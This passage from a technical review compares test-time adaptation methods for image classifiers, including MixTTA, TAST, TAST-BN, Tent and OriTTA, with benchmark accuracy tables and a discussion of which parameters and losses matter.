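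Accuracy was highest with r = 4 for all five methods and slightly lower with r = 8 or 16. A full mixing matrix reduced the accuracy of all five to 0.1%, the rate of random guessing. Jung and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and unstable optimization. They do not report results for the full matrix with a lower learning rate, so step size could again be responsible.

Results were less consistent on a ResNet-50 with group normalization. MixTTA raised Tent's accuracy from 28.8% to 32.4%, but the unadapted network already had 31.4%. It lowered DeYO's average from 45.3% to 44.4%, because accuracy on fog fell from 56.3% to 20.2%. When the stream mixed all 15 corruptions, MixTTA lowered Tent's accuracy from 14.1% to 10.5%.

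### Modules added after the network

Instead of changing the network, Jang, Chung and Chung (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*, attached 20 small modules to its output features. Their method, TAST, starts each module with random weights and trains it during use:

1. The frozen network computes the features of each new picture. As in T3A, the method stores features of earlier pictures under their predicted classes.
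2. It finds the stored features nearest to the new picture's.
3. Each module transforms all these features and forms a prototype for every class. The classes that it assigns to the neighbours become the pseudo-label for the new picture.
4. The method takes one or three gradient steps to make each module's prediction agree with the pseudo-label, then averages the modules' predictions.

A variant, TAST-BN, uses the same pseudo-labels but trains the batch-normalization layers instead of added modules. Jang and colleagues compared the two methods and a combination of them on the four domain generalization benchmarks used for T3A. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18.

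| Parameters trained | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.9% | 79.3% | 62.1% | 40.6% | 64.2% |
| None, but predictions from neighbours | 76.2% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 41.9% | 65.8% |
| Added modules | 77.3% | 81.9% | 63.7% | 42.6% | 66.4% |
| Batch normalization | 75.2% | 87.1% | 62.8% | 39.4% | 66.1% |
| Both | 75.2% | 85.5% | 62.0% | 38.5% | 65.3% |

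Training both sets gave a lower average than training either one alone. Jang and colleagues suggest that the sets interfere because the modules start out random and the features they receive keep changing as the normalization layers adapt. That problem would be specific to these modules rather than common to all larger sets. AcTTA's parameters initially have no effect on the network, and on the transformer they worked best when trained together with γ and β.

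The modules themselves contribute little. Predictions from neighbours reach 65.8% without any training, and a single trained module lowers that to 65.3%. Only averaging several modules improves the result, by 0.6 points with 20 modules. Standard deviations on individual benchmarks reach 2.4 points, so the averages of 66.4% and 66.1% do not establish a ranking. The differences on individual benchmarks are larger, with batch normalization 5 points ahead on PACS and 3 points behind on TerraIncognita.

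Adapting only after the feature extractor is not enough for corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-50 had an error of 29.1% without adaptation, 26.6% with the modules and 13.1% with TAST-BN. Part of the gap between the two methods must come from re-estimating the normalization statistics, which the module version doesn't do because its network is frozen. But the modules are much faster, taking 7.7 seconds to adapt a ResNet-18 to VLCS, compared with 81.5 seconds for TAST-BN.

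### Changing the loss and keeping γ and β

Tent and TAST-BN both train the batch-normalization layers, but they use different losses. On the four benchmarks, Tent averaged 62.8% and TAST-BN 66.1%, a difference of 3.3 points. Training modules instead of the normalization layers, while keeping TAST's type of pseudo-label, changed the average by only 0.3 points.

When pictures arrive one at a time, changing the loss can have a much larger effect than changing which parameters are adapted. Jung and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalization in this setting, and got nearly equal accuracies on ImageNet-C, 23.9% and 24.1%. Adding MixTTA's channel mixing raised the first to 30.2%. OriTTA, Hwang and colleagues' method, adapts the same parameters as Tent but replaces entropy with fixed class targets, and it reached 49.6%. Not all of that gain comes from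 the loss, because OriTTA also stores one picture per class and resets the model when too many of the stored pictures receive the same prediction.
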